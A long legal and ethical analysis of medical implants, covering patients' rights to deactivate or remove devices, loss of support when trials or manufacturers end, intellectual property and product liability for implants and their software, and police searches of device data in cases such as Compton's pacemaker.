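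*The ethics of explantation* gives considerable weight to two other criteria. One is whether the device performs a significant part of an organ's function, by whatever physical means. By this criterion, the case for treating an artificial heart as a body part is equally strong whether or not it produces a pulse. The other is how the patient sees the device. People with an implanted heart pump commonly experience it as part of their body, while people with a defibrillator more often think of it as something foreign. The patient's view can't be sufficient, though, because a smartphone might then count as a body part.

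This approach has a disadvantage for the patient. If an implant is legally and morally like an organ, the wearer has a strong right to keep it, but a doctor may turn it off only in circumstances that would justify stopping the organ. *The ethics of explantation* accepts this and says that deactivating a total artificial heart at the patient's request would amount to killing. A pacemaker wearer might therefore want a judge to treat the device as part of her body when someone attacks it, but as a treatment that can be stopped when she is dying. Courts could do this if they classified the device separately in each dispute.

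### What doctors will agree to

In 2022 Portig and colleagues sent a questionnaire to all 288 hospital cardiology departments in Germany and received 247 replies from 137 of them. Eighty-four percent of respondents thought it possible and right to switch off a pacemaker at the patient's request. They were much less willing to do so when asked about particular patients, all of whom depended on the device, understood the consequences and had their families' support.

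| Patient who asks for deactivation | Cardiologists who would agree |
|---|---|
| Aged 85, expected to die within hours or days | 61% |
| Aged 60, with pancreatic cancer and about three months to live | 28% |
| Aged 75, fairly healthy, doesn't want machines to keep him alive past that age | 14% |

Lampert and colleagues' reasoning implies that all three have the same right to refuse. The cardiologists who said no mostly feared causing distressing symptoms or an immediate death for which they would feel responsible, or being prosecuted for illegally assisting a death. Only one of 247 respondents raised the biofixture objection, that a pacemaker is an integral part of the patient's body.

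The fear of prosecution is understandable, since Portig and colleagues describe German law on switching off pacemakers as unsettled. *EHRA Expert Consensus Statement on the management of cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, the European counterpart of the American statement, concentrates on defibrillators in patients with an irreversible or terminal illness. European guidelines from 2021 address pacemaker refusals in a single sentence, which recognises competent patients' right to refuse.

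Even under the American statement, a doctor with a moral objection may decline to act, but must not abandon the patient and should find a willing colleague. Since the patient can't reprogram the device without help, her right is of little use if the whole hospital objects.

That seems to have happened to an 89-year-old woman in Hampshire, England. Irwin Mitchell's *Woman Takes Legal Action After NHS Trust Refuses To Deactivate Her Pacemaker* reports that she was in significant pain, had needed round-the-clock nursing since a bad fall in October 2021, and had repeatedly asked Frimley Park hospital to switch off her pacemaker. The hospital refused, so she took legal action based on the ordinary right to refuse treatment. The campaign group Dignity in Dying had used the same argument for another British patient, Nina Adamowicz. Its statement, *In response to a UK patient requesting that doctors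 turn off her pacemaker*, says the law was very clear but calls the case ground-breaking because the treatment she was refusing was inside her body. Doctors and courts were more used to applying the principle to other kinds of treatment.

Some patients can avoid the argument by waiting for their pacemaker or defibrillator battery to run down, because replacing the unit requires an operation that they can refuse like any other. *Cardiac implantable electronic device upgrades and downgrades*, an international consensus statement, recommends discussing the option of declining a replacement with defibrillator patients as early as the original implantation, where appropriate. It reports that up to 15 percent of patients would consider declining even when they are not near the end of life.

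A doctor may respect a patient's refusal of treatment for a failing natural heart, but may not stop that heart a month early. So even if a doctor may let a device's battery run out in March, switching the device off in February could still be killing.

### Taking the device out

A few patients want the implant removed. Lampert and colleagues say that a doctor need not agree, because reprogramming the implant has the same effect without the risk of infection or damage from surgery. Although patients may refuse treatment, they can't insist on a harmful procedure. Removal is unusual because it involves both refusing one treatment, the implant, and asking for another, the surgery.

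*The ethics of explantation* describes two patients whose doctors removed their implants at their request. A woman wanted her cochlear implant removed to strengthen her identity as a member of the Deaf community. Her doctors offered to deactivate it, or to remove only part of it so that she could have another one later. She refused both offers, although she knew that she could never have an implant in either ear again, and after long consultations the doctors removed it completely. The other patient disliked the look of his defibrillator and didn't believe he needed it, although his doctors told him it had already saved his life twice. They eventually removed it. Four months later his heart stopped, a bystander saved him, and he demanded and received a new defibrillator.

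Switching the implant off would have protected the woman from unwanted sound but wouldn't have given her what she was asking for, which is a reason not to treat removal as just a riskier form of deactivation. The surgery was fairly uncomplicated, and her doctors might have decided differently about an implant in the brainstem.

### When the trial or the company ends

A surgeon who removed a working implant from an unwilling patient would ordinarily commit battery, no matter who owned the device. Patients more often lose an implant because nobody will pay to keep it working.

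In a trial of deep brain stimulation for severe depression, some participants improved and wanted to keep their stimulators afterwards. *The ethics of explantation* reports that they could keep them only if they paid for it themselves or found a charitable donor. The project covered removal or a rechargeable battery, which was more than most sponsors of such trials offered. A participant who then agrees to removal consents mainly because she can't afford to keep the device.

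From about 1975 to 2005, the Dobelle project implanted electrodes on the visual cortex of blind people and connected the electrodes to a camera. This let some subjects find their way around or detect objects. Subjects paid up to $200,000. The project was American but operated in Portugal because it lacked approval from the US regulator. Those who benefited felt a profound loss when their devices failed or the study ended.

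The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code of ethics for medical research, requires plans for participants to keep access to an intervention that has proved beneficial if they still need it. The ethicist Joseph Fins wants researchers who implant a neural device to accept responsibility for ongoing care and its costs. *The ethics of explantation* goes further and says that participants should be able to keep a beneficial implant free of charge, and that nobody should start a trial without the money for this. One group of clinicians and ethicists argued that researchers need not always pay even for removal, because such duties could make some research unaffordable. But a trial's budget is set before anyone has surgery, so it could include the cost of looking after participants.

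These are ethical standards, and existing legal rights don't easily replace them. The right to bodily integrity stops other people from interfering with an implant but doesn't oblige anyone to supply a battery. Declaring the stimulator part of the patient would not change this, because people with failing natural organs don't automatically have a claim against a particular company either.

Patients who received an approved commercial device can face the same problem. More than 350 people had surgery to receive Second Sight's Argus "bionic eye", which gave them a limited form of vision. *Intellectual property rights over 'integrated' medical devices* (McMahon and Kolawole, 2025) reports that after the company ran into financial difficulties in 2020, some users said their devices stopped working or malfunctioned, and that they could no longer get upgrades. Losing the vision they had regained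 caused them great distress.

These people needed spare parts, software and help from people who knew how the system worked. Nobody had attacked them or taken anything from them. Under the British notice of 1983 they would have owned their implants, but owning the hardware would not have given them any of the things they needed.

### Code, locks and spare parts

Another firm or a skilled user might be able to keep an abandoned device going, but intellectual property law can prevent this. In 2018, Quigley and Ayihongbe asked who should control the software in an implant, and whether outsiders should control a device that has become integrated with a person. McMahon and Kolawole examine the question in detail, mainly for Europe.

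A patient who receives a pacemaker doesn't acquire the copyright in its code. EU law protects computer programs, including those built into hardware, as literary works, generally until 70 years after the author's death, so the protection may outlast both the device and the patient. The copyright holder can prevent others from copying the code, and can sometimes prevent modifications that involve making a copy. Many manufacturers also add digital locks, which can disable a device if somebody tries to change its software, even to repair it.

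Patents cover inventions, not the text of the code. Manufacturers can patent a device's parts, the way it works and the process for making it. Manufacturers can also patent software that has a technical effect, such as controlling the device.

McMahon and Kolawole use a closed-loop insulin pump, linked to a phone app, as an example. Patents may cover the pump's components and some of its software, copyright covers the code, a design right may cover the pump's appearance, and a trademark covers the brand. The manufacturer may also keep some of its methods secret.

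Suppose a diabetic finds that her insulin pump reacts too slowly after meals and asks a programmer friend to adjust it. Even though the pump is hers and treats her own body, the friend might infringe copyright by copying the code to change it, or trigger a lock that stops the pump. There is a good safety argument for restricting such changes, since a wrong dose of insulin can kill. But copyright is a poor tool for preventing dangerous changes, because it lets the manufacturer object just as easily to a careful improvement, for reasons that may have nothing to do with safety.

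Physical repairs raise a similar problem. Replacing a worn part may infringe a patent if it amounts to making the patented product again, which depends largely on how central the part is to the invention. As a result, only the manufacturer or a firm with its permission may be able to offer repairs commercially, and it can charge more because it lacks competition. An EU directive on designs, adopted in October 2024, contains a "repair clause" for component parts of complex products. McMahon and Kolawole describe the clause as limited. Design rights cover only a product's appearance, so the clause doesn't help with patents or code.

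Governments can sometimes force a patent holder to license an invention to others. But an applicant needs a separate compulsory licence for each patent in each country, and these licences don't cover copyright. Someone trying to keep an abandoned implant working could obtain every available compulsory licence and still have no right to copy its software.

Judges have some discretion to protect patients when a patent holder sues. In *Edwards Lifesciences v Boston Scientific* (2018), the English High Court considered the Sapien 3, a replacement heart valve that infringed a competitor's patent. The usual remedy is an injunction, an order to stop infringing, but the court made an exception for patients who had no other suitable valve. It also let doctors keep implanting the Sapien 3 for 12 months while they retrained, with a possible extension. One doctor estimated that becoming fully familiar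 with an alternative valve would take about 50 operations. The judge also accepted that rushed training would disrupt waiting lists.

The ruling shows that a patient's health can outweigh the immediate enforcement of a patent. But it concerned future operations, so it doesn't establish what a court would do about spare parts or software for a device someone already depends on. Courts grant such exceptions at their discretion, and often only temporarily. McMahon and Kolawole add that many patent disputes never reach a judgment, because litigation is expensive and the accused company may settle by agreeing to withdraw its product. The patients who need the device are not parties to that settlement.

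## Who pays when an implant is defective?

A manufacturer can control an implant's code and spare parts long after a hospital has bought the device, and the law also holds the manufacturer responsible for the device's safety. For liability purposes, a pacemaker is still a product after it is implanted, even in Germany, where the prevailing doctrine no longer classifies it as a "thing" in the legal sense.

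Product liability is a manufacturer's duty to compensate people harmed by its defective products. Under a 1985 European Union directive, which member states had to write into their own laws, a patient doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* sets out the main definitions. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect", given how the manufacturer presented it, how people could be expected to use it and when it went on sale. The manufacturer pays for death, personal injury and damage to other property, but not for the defective product itself.

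These rules are compatible with the German doctrine because the defect usually arises before the operation, when the pacemaker is still an ordinary object.

### Bandages, wheelchairs and pacemakers

American and European regulators both classify medical devices by risk. The US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) describes three American classes. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves. A device belongs in Class III if lighter controls can't give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, and if it sustains life, matters greatly to health or could be unreasonably dangerous. The EU has four classes and puts pacemakers and other powered implants in the highest-risk class.

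Whether an injured patient may sue can depend on how the device reached the American market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may grant a new Class III device premarket approval after reviewing its design, label and evidence, which takes an average of 1,200 hours. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already exempt from that process. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices of all kinds by this shorter route and gave premarket approval to 32.

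### The pacemakers nobody tested

In 2005 the manufacturer Guidant, later part of Boston Scientific, warned doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers could degrade, which would drain the battery early and might stop the pacing without warning. It also warned that a magnetic switch in one model of defibrillator could stick, leaving the device unable to treat dangerously fast heart rhythms. Guidant advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers and offered new ones free. For the defibrillators, it recommended only that doctors reprogram the devices to disable the switch.

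Surgeons replaced the pacemakers of two German patients and the defibrillator of a third. The patients' health insurers took over their claims and sued Boston Scientific's German subsidiary. One insurer asked for €2,655.38 and €5,914.07 for the pacemaker patients. The other asked for about €20,400 for the defibrillator patient, which an appeal court reduced to €5,952.80.

The insurer could not prove that either of the old pacemakers was faulty, because someone had destroyed both without testing them. It relied on expert evidence that this model was 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail early. The BGH's *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen an den Gerichtshof der Europäischen Union* (2013), the order that sent the case to the EU's highest court, records only four confirmed failures among 46,000 defibrillators, or about one in 11,500, and a fifth suspected one. The hospital had reported a faulty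 switch in the patient's own defibrillator, but the appeal court hadn't settled whether the fault existed, so the BGH assumed that the device was sound.

The manufacturer argued that heart specialists' expectations should set the standard, since they know that no implant is perfectly safe. The BGH thought the patient's expectations mattered more, because the patient relies on the device. It thought a patient could probably expect a failure rate close to zero.

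The Court of Justice of the European Union largely adopted this view in *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH v AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015). Patients with pacemakers and defibrillators are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety because they are especially vulnerable and a failure could do them exceptional harm. If a group or production series of such devices has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in it as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty.

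The court also held that replacement surgery can count as damage from personal injury, but only if it is necessary to remove the defect. The pacemakers met this condition, given Guidant's advice to consider replacing them. For the defibrillators, the German courts had to decide whether disabling the switch would have been enough. Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015) reports that the BGH sent that question back to the appeal court in June 2015.

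A patient could therefore have a claim for personal injury even though the pacemaker had never stopped working. Phillip Coldwell received no compensation in Tennessee for an artificial foot that had snapped, but replacing it did not require surgery. Because surgery to replace a pacemaker itself injures the patient, the EU judges did not need to classify the pacemaker as part of the patient.

The ruling lets patients prove their case without waiting for a possibly fatal failure. But a manufacturer's safety warning can become the main evidence against it, which gives the company a reason to word its warnings cautiously or delay them. The threshold is also vague because, as Noerr points out, neither court said how high the risk must be or whether a single faulty device could make a whole series defective.

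### The hip that did break

A woman in Germany received an artificial hip in August 2007. Its ceramic lining broke, and surgeons replaced the hip in July 2011. Unlike Charles Bodine, who claimed from his employer in Colorado, she sued the manufacturer, so she had to prove a defect.

The patient lost in the BGH's *Produkthaftung* (2023). Her lining was 36 millimetres across, and linings of that size from this manufacturer broke in 0.82 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for linings of the same material in all sizes. A wider joint needs a thinner lining, but it also moves more freely and is less likely to dislocate, so the court accepted the extra risk in exchange for these benefits. There wasn't enough data to show that other manufacturers' 36-millimetre linings broke less often. The manufacturer also didn't have to warn of a higher risk in 2007, because the first breakages came to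 light in 2009.

Her lawyers also relied on *Boston Scientific*. The judges said that surgeons in the earlier cases had operated to prevent a future failure, while hers had operated because the hip had already failed, so even if the whole series was suspect, that suspicion hadn't caused her operation. They did not decide whether the EU ruling applies to artificial hips, a point on which German courts and scholars disagree.

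This distinction is strange because two patients whose pacemakers may have been perfectly good had a claim for surgery, but a woman whose hip lining broke after four years did not. Her type of lining broke more than 90 times as often as the defibrillators were known to have failed. The severity of the harm better explains the different results, since a broken hip lining is painful and a defibrillator that doesn't fire can be fatal. The appeal court had reasoned this way when it said that nobody would replace a working hip because of a 0.82 percent risk. That is a reason to set a lower safety standard for hips, but it doesn't explain why a suspect series should stop mattering once the patient's own device has failed.

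### What FDA approval blocks

After Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, his doctor tried to widen a diseased artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter, a thin tube with an inflatable tip. The label advised against using it in arteries as calcified as his, or inflating it beyond eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

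The catheter was a Class III device with premarket approval. A 1976 federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a state's ordinary liability rules count as such requirements. Since the FDA had approved this particular catheter and its label, a New York jury couldn't in effect demand a safer one. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* gives the vote as eight to one and lists strict liability, breach of implied warranty and negligent design, testing or labelling among the claims affected.

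Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking a federal requirement, for instance by departing from the approved specifications, provided that state law demands nothing more. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. The trial court had not barred a claim that Medtronic made the catheter carelessly in breach of federal law, and the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the rest of the suit could be reframed as parallel claims. The ruling also doesn't protect the makers of most devices that entered the market by the shorter route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court had let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker because the FDA had checked only its equivalence to older devices. Patients can also still sue a doctor who ignores the label.

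American patients therefore tend to have the weakest claims over the devices that the FDA has examined most closely, including many that keep them alive. European judges treated the patient's dependence on such a device as a reason to demand more of the manufacturer. A reasonable defence of the American rule is that the regulator considers all the patients a device might help, while a jury sees only the one it harmed. The FDA once approved a heart pump for children although fewer than half of those using it survived, because they had few alternatives. But the FDA bases approval on what is known before a device goes on sale, and a seal that degrades over several years may pass every test. The FDA can then withdraw its approval, but this doesn't compensate anyone.

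### Software becomes a product

Legislators wrote the 1985 directive mainly for physical goods, and lawyers disagreed about whether software on its own was a product. Under Directive 2024/2853, which replaces it, software, including AI systems, is a product. The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules will still govern many people's implants for years.

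Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably wasn't there when the product went on the market. That defence makes more sense for an artificial hip than for a device whose software changes every few months. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that under the new rules a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, for as long as it controls the software.

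The new directive also makes some claims easier to prove. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect once the claimant shows that one is likely. Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that consumers can claim for lost data. But *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people, not for money the agent loses. Branding also mattered under the old directive, when the BGH treated Boston Scientific's subsidiary as the defibrillator's manufacturer because its predecessor's name was on the patient's device card.

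Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they won't all be ready. Germany's new law takes effect that day. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky reported that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so until Austria passes its statute, an injured patient there may have to rely on the old law.

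The directive deals with defective products, so it is less help against a clinic that sets up a sound AI system carelessly. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

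### An update that misreads its user

Suppose a woman with a spinal injury receives an approved brain implant in Germany in 2027 and uses it to steer a powered wheelchair. One night the manufacturer updates the decoder. The next morning she tries to stop at a kerb, the decoder classifies the signal as "forward", and she falls and breaks her wrist. The electrodes and the computer are undamaged.

Under the new rules the decoder is a product and the broken wrist is a personal injury. The manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that the decoder worked when she got it, because it later sent the update. The argument will probably be about proof. Brain signals vary from day to day, so the manufacturer may say that hers were unusual that morning. Its records should show whether the decoder's accuracy dropped after the update, and she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose them.

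A second user has received the same update but hasn't had an accident. *Boston Scientific* might help him, perhaps more than it helped the pacemaker patients, because copies of an update are identical while pacemakers from one series vary. But engineers often tune a decoder to each user's brain, so an error could affect the first user and not him. He would also struggle to claim for surgery to replace the implant, because the manufacturer can restore the old version remotely, much as doctors could disable the defibrillator's switch. If the company had collapsed, he might need an operation, but there might be nobody left to pay for it.

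In the United States, a manufacturer with premarket approval must get the FDA's approval for any change that affects safety. If it sent the update without that approval, the woman could bring a parallel claim, but if the FDA had approved the update, *Riegel* would block most of her case.

The man with ALS would find it harder to claim, even in Germany, if an update to an approved version of his system turned his speech into gibberish for a week. As with a remote attack on his decoder, he would have no injured tissue or recognised illness, and the decoder's failure looks like damage to the product itself, which the directive excludes. If he lost his job because of a garbled message, that would be a financial loss without an injury. His best argument is that losing the ability to speak is a personal injury, whether the cause is a damaged nerve or a faulty decoder. The new directive doesn't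 define personal injury closely enough to rule this out, and in 2015 the Court of Justice said that judges should interpret the equivalent phrase in the old directive broadly.

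## Can police search a device in or on the body?

Besides helping a user prove a claim against the manufacturer, a device's records can help the police prove a case against the user. In 2016, detectives in Ohio obtained the recordings from a man's pacemaker because they suspected he had burned down his own house.

Two amendments to the US Constitution limit what the police can do with such a device. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. In a criminal investigation, this usually means the police need a warrant. A judge or magistrate should grant one only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect the search to turn up evidence of a crime. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling anyone to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. A warrant doesn't override this protection,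 which covers only testimony.

Whether a device counts as part of the person or as a thing matters less here than in the compensation cases. The Fourth Amendment protects both "persons" and "effects" (belongings), so it covers a pacemaker whether a court treats it as part of the patient or as a possession. Fifth Amendment protection depends on the distinction between physical evidence and testimony.

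### Blood and lie detectors

The leading case on that distinction concerned drunk driving. A man named Schmerber was in hospital after a car accident when a police officer smelled alcohol on his breath and arrested him. He refused a breath test and, on his lawyer's advice, a blood test. A doctor drew his blood anyway at the officer's direction, and a court convicted Schmerber partly on the result.

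In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state had compelled Schmerber to provide incriminating evidence by taking a sample of his blood. It still rejected his Fifth Amendment claim, because the state may make a suspect the source of "real or physical evidence" as long as it doesn't compel "communications" or "testimony". Schmerber took part in the test only as a donor, and the result depended entirely on chemical analysis. The Court relied on an earlier case in which Justice Holmes saw nothing wrong with making a defendant put on a blouse, which turned out to fit him.

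The court also warned about lie detectors. Using one seems like collecting physical evidence, because it measures changes in the body, but the purpose is to get answers from the suspect. The court said that judging people's guilt from their physiological responses, "whether willed or not", would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". This remark wasn't needed to decide the case, because Schmerber hadn't been given a lie detector test, but it is the part of the opinion that matters most for devices that read the brain.

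On the Fourth Amendment, the court held that taking blood is a search of the person and ordinarily requires a warrant. The officer didn't need one because the alcohol was disappearing from Schmerber's blood. The court also considered that a doctor had drawn the blood in a hospital and that, for most people, the procedure involves "virtually no risk, trauma, or pain". An operation to remove a pacemaker does involve these, so police would need a much stronger justification to have one removed as evidence. They seldom need the device, however, because they can download its data through the skin.

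### Ross Compton's pacemaker

Ross Compton's house in Middletown, Ohio, caught fire on 19 September 2016, causing nearly $400,000 in damage. He had extensive medical problems, a pacemaker and an artificial heart implant with an external pump. He told police that the fire woke him and that he packed some belongings into a suitcase and bags, broke his bedroom window with a cane, threw the luggage out, climbed out after it and took it to his car.

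Investigators already had reasons to doubt him. Seyfarth's *Pacemaker Data May Be Smoking Gun in Aggravated Arson Case* (2017) mentions that the fire appeared to have started in several places at once, and Fortune (2017) reports that police found gasoline on his clothes and shoes. They then got a warrant for all the electronic data in his pacemaker, including his heart rate, heart rhythms and the demand on the device before, during and after the fire.

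A cardiologist reviewed the data and thought it "highly improbable" that a man with Compton's medical conditions could have packed and carried so much in the time he described. In January 2017 prosecutors obtained an indictment for aggravated arson and insurance fraud. A police lieutenant said the data was some of the key evidence that allowed them to charge him. Still, a heart rhythm can't show who lit a fire, and the cardiologist's opinion was relevant only to whether Compton was telling the truth about his luggage.

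Compton's lawyer, Glenn Rossi, asked Judge Charles Pater to exclude the pacemaker data. According to Journal-News' *Defense wants Middletown man’s pacemaker evidence tossed in arson case*, Rossi argued that nobody can expect more privacy in anything than in "the beating of one's own heart". The prosecutor replied that courts had let police with a warrant take blood and stomach contents, and that this was more intrusive than downloading data.

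Dayton Daily News' *Pacemaker case a sign of more data-driven investigations, court cases* describes the July 2017 hearing. A witness from Medtronic, which made the pacemaker, testified that downloading the data takes 90 seconds to two minutes and doesn't pierce the skin. Rossi said the process was still invasive, and that police had told Compton they would arrest him if he didn't comply. Rossi also tried to distinguish the data from a blood sample, since everyone has blood but only some people have a pacemaker.

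Pater let the prosecution use the data. He said that information can be specific to one person without being especially private, and that there were other facts about the inside of his body that he would much rather keep private than how his heart was beating. "It is just not that big of a deal," he said. According to Varone's *Pacemaker Data Admissible in Ohio Arson Prosecution*, the ruling held that using the data didn't violate Compton's expectations of privacy and that seizing it wasn't unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

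The result was probably right under existing law, as Rosenzweig argued at the time in *The Tell-Tale Heart* (2017). The Fourth Amendment objection is much weaker if the police had a valid warrant, and *Schmerber* answers the Fifth Amendment objection. Rosenzweig was still uneasy, because taking the data felt like a different sort of invasion from taking fingerprints or blood. One difference is that a blood test measures what is in a suspect's body after the police have become interested in him, whereas Compton's pacemaker had been recording before anyone suspected him.

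Pater's stated reason is weaker than his ruling. He ranked the data by how embarrassing it was, and a heart rate isn't very embarrassing. But this heart rate showed how hard a man had been exerting himself in his own home at night, and he couldn't have avoided creating the record. A law professor told the Dayton Daily News that people with pacemakers should be aware that the devices collect data. That is sensible advice for people with fitness trackers, because they can take the devices off, but people with pacemakers don't have that option.

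Three days after the hearing, a judge in a separate civil case ruled that the insurer did not have to pay for the house, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Compton failed to appear in court in March 2018, days before his criminal trial, and was back in custody by July. Journal-News' *Is using pacemaker data ‘stealing personal information’?* reports that his new lawyers then tried another argument, that doctor-patient privilege protected the data. They said hospital technicians had collected it for a doctor's use and Compton had never waived his privilege. The prosecutors answered that they had obtained the data with a warrant and that it wasn't a privileged communication. Pater agreed with the prosecutors, and the defence appealed.

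The appeal court planned to hear arguments in May 2020 but postponed the hearing because of the coronavirus. Compton died before it was held, according to the local newspaper, Journal-News' *Prosecutor*. No jury weighed the pacemaker evidence and no higher court reviewed Pater's decision, so *State v. Compton* remains one trial court's ruling and does not bind other courts.

The police in Compton's case got a warrant, so Pater did not have to decide whether they needed one. Judge Duhart (2025), writing for another Ohio appeals court, upheld a trial court's ruling that police needed a warrant to obtain toxicology results for a criminal investigation.

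### Heroin in an artificial leg

Officers sometimes search a device for something hidden inside it. At the American border they can search people with less justification than elsewhere, and without probable cause. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Carter*, customs officers patted down a traveller and found a vial and a cocaine spoon attached to his artificial leg. He then took the leg off, and it contained 63 packets of heroin.

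The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said mere suspicion was enough for the pat-down. It assumed, without deciding, that making Carter remove the leg was equivalent to a strip search, and assessed the officers' grounds on that basis.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and two neighbouring states, considered a similar search in *United States v. McMurray* (1984). It used a sliding scale, on which more intrusive searches require more suspicion. The inspectors had not touched McMurray or used force, and removing his prosthesis had exposed no intimate part of his body. The judges declined to say exactly where an artificial limb belongs on the scale. They held only that this search was no more intrusive than an unforced body-cavity search, and that the inspectors had enough suspicion even for that.

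Both courts compared the leg with the body rather than with a suitcase, which customs officers can open without any particular suspicion. The comparison helps the wearer, but it covers only how far officers touch or expose the body. A traveller who hands over an artificial leg may be unable to stand or walk out of the room, and the factors listed in *McMurray* leave that out. Losing the ability to stand or leave seems at least as good a reason for requiring suspicion as embarrassment is.

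### "An important feature of human anatomy"

A phone may reveal more about its owner than an artificial leg does, even though it is not attached to the body. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court said that people carry phones so constantly that a visitor from Mars might take them for "an important feature of human anatomy".

Police may search a handbag without a warrant when they arrest its owner. The court decided that they may not search a phone in the same way, because a phone holds "vast quantities of personal information". This protects a phone as an unusually revealing possession. The court would have reached the same decision without the remark about the Martian, so the remark is weak support for the argument that a device can be part of a person without being joined to the body.

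The Supreme Court relied more on the remark in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of location records for a suspect's phone without getting a warrant. The court called a phone almost a "feature of human anatomy" to explain why it tracks its owner's movements so closely. People leave their cars but take their phones into homes and doctors' offices, so a record of where the phone went is very nearly a record of where the person went. The court held that obtaining the records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements.

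The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to shorter periods and more precise records. After an armed robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a warrant to require Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine and then three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. Google's service logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could show which floor of a building the phone was on.

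The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, rejected this argument because phones are indispensable to modern life, and people who use an app in the ordinary way are not really sharing their information with anyone who might pass it to the police. The court held that obtaining the data was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the unusual warrant made it reasonable.

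A patient whose pacemaker sends readings to its manufacturer has a stronger version of Chatrie's argument, because someone who needs a pacemaker has less choice than Google's users did. They could switch the service off, though Google warned some of them that their devices wouldn't work correctly if they did. The case concerned location data, so a judge would have to extend the reasoning to heartbeats, but it would be odd to protect a record of which floor someone was on and not a record of how their heart was working. The extension would probably stop police from getting the readings from the manufacturer without a warrant. It would not have helped Compton, because the police in his case had a warrant.

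Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but wanted the court to abandon expectations of privacy and rely on property rights alone. For people with implants, that could bring back the unsettled question of who owns the device and raise another about who owns its data. The majority refused, saying that privacy does not depend on property.

### Fingerprints that unlock phones

American courts generally accept that, under the Fifth Amendment, police can't force a suspect to reveal a phone's passcode, because that would mean disclosing something he knows. Courts disagree about whether police can force him to unlock the phone with his fingerprint.

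In the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Payne* (2024), California highway officers stopped a parolee because of his car's tinted windows. He refused to give them his phone's passcode. By his account, which the government accepted for the appeal, he was handcuffed in a patrol car when an officer grabbed his thumb and used it to unlock the phone. It contained a video of cash and what looked like bags of fentanyl.

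The court held that this was not testimony. It borrowed a comparison from an earlier Supreme Court case: a suspect might have to surrender the key to a strongbox but not reveal the combination to a safe. The court likened using Payne's thumb to taking the key, because it required "no cognitive exertion" and the officer could have done it if Payne had been unconscious. Payne also cited *Riley*, but the judges replied that *Riley* concerned whether a search is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, while a Fifth Amendment claim depends only on whether the government has compelled incriminating testimony.

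In *United States v. Brown*, the D.C. Circuit (2025) reached the opposite result for one defendant, Peter Schwartz, whom a jury had convicted over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. An FBI agent ordered Schwartz to open his phone, and he put his thumb on it. The court said that this act expressed several thoughts, including that he knew how to open the phone and that his thumb was the password. If the agent had made him say those things aloud, they would clearly have been testimony.

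The judges used the lie detector as an example to support this. They said a suspect's racing heartbeat during questioning is a physical representation of a thought such as "I am scared to say this". They therefore considered the heartbeat testimony, unlike a blood sample or an appearance in a line-up, which expresses no thought beyond a willingness to follow orders.

The court sent the case back for a ruling on whether the phone evidence had affected the verdict, but a presidential pardon ended the proceedings, as Police1 notes. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* describes a deepening split among the lower courts. State courts are also divided, since Oregon's highest court treats a compelled fingerprint unlock as testimony and Minnesota's doesn't.

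The two federal rulings are technically compatible. The Ninth Circuit said that its answer might have been different if the officer had made Payne choose the finger, and the D.C. Circuit pointed out that Schwartz had been made to choose. But together the rulings have the unattractive consequence that an officer may lose the evidence if he orders a suspect to open his phone, yet may keep it if he seizes the suspect's hand.

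### Are decoded words testimony?

Compton's heartbeat was physical evidence, while the racing heartbeat in *Brown* would be testimony, even though a sensor might record both in the same way. The difference is that nobody was questioning Compton when his pacemaker recorded his heart rate, so it wasn't a response to anything the police had said.

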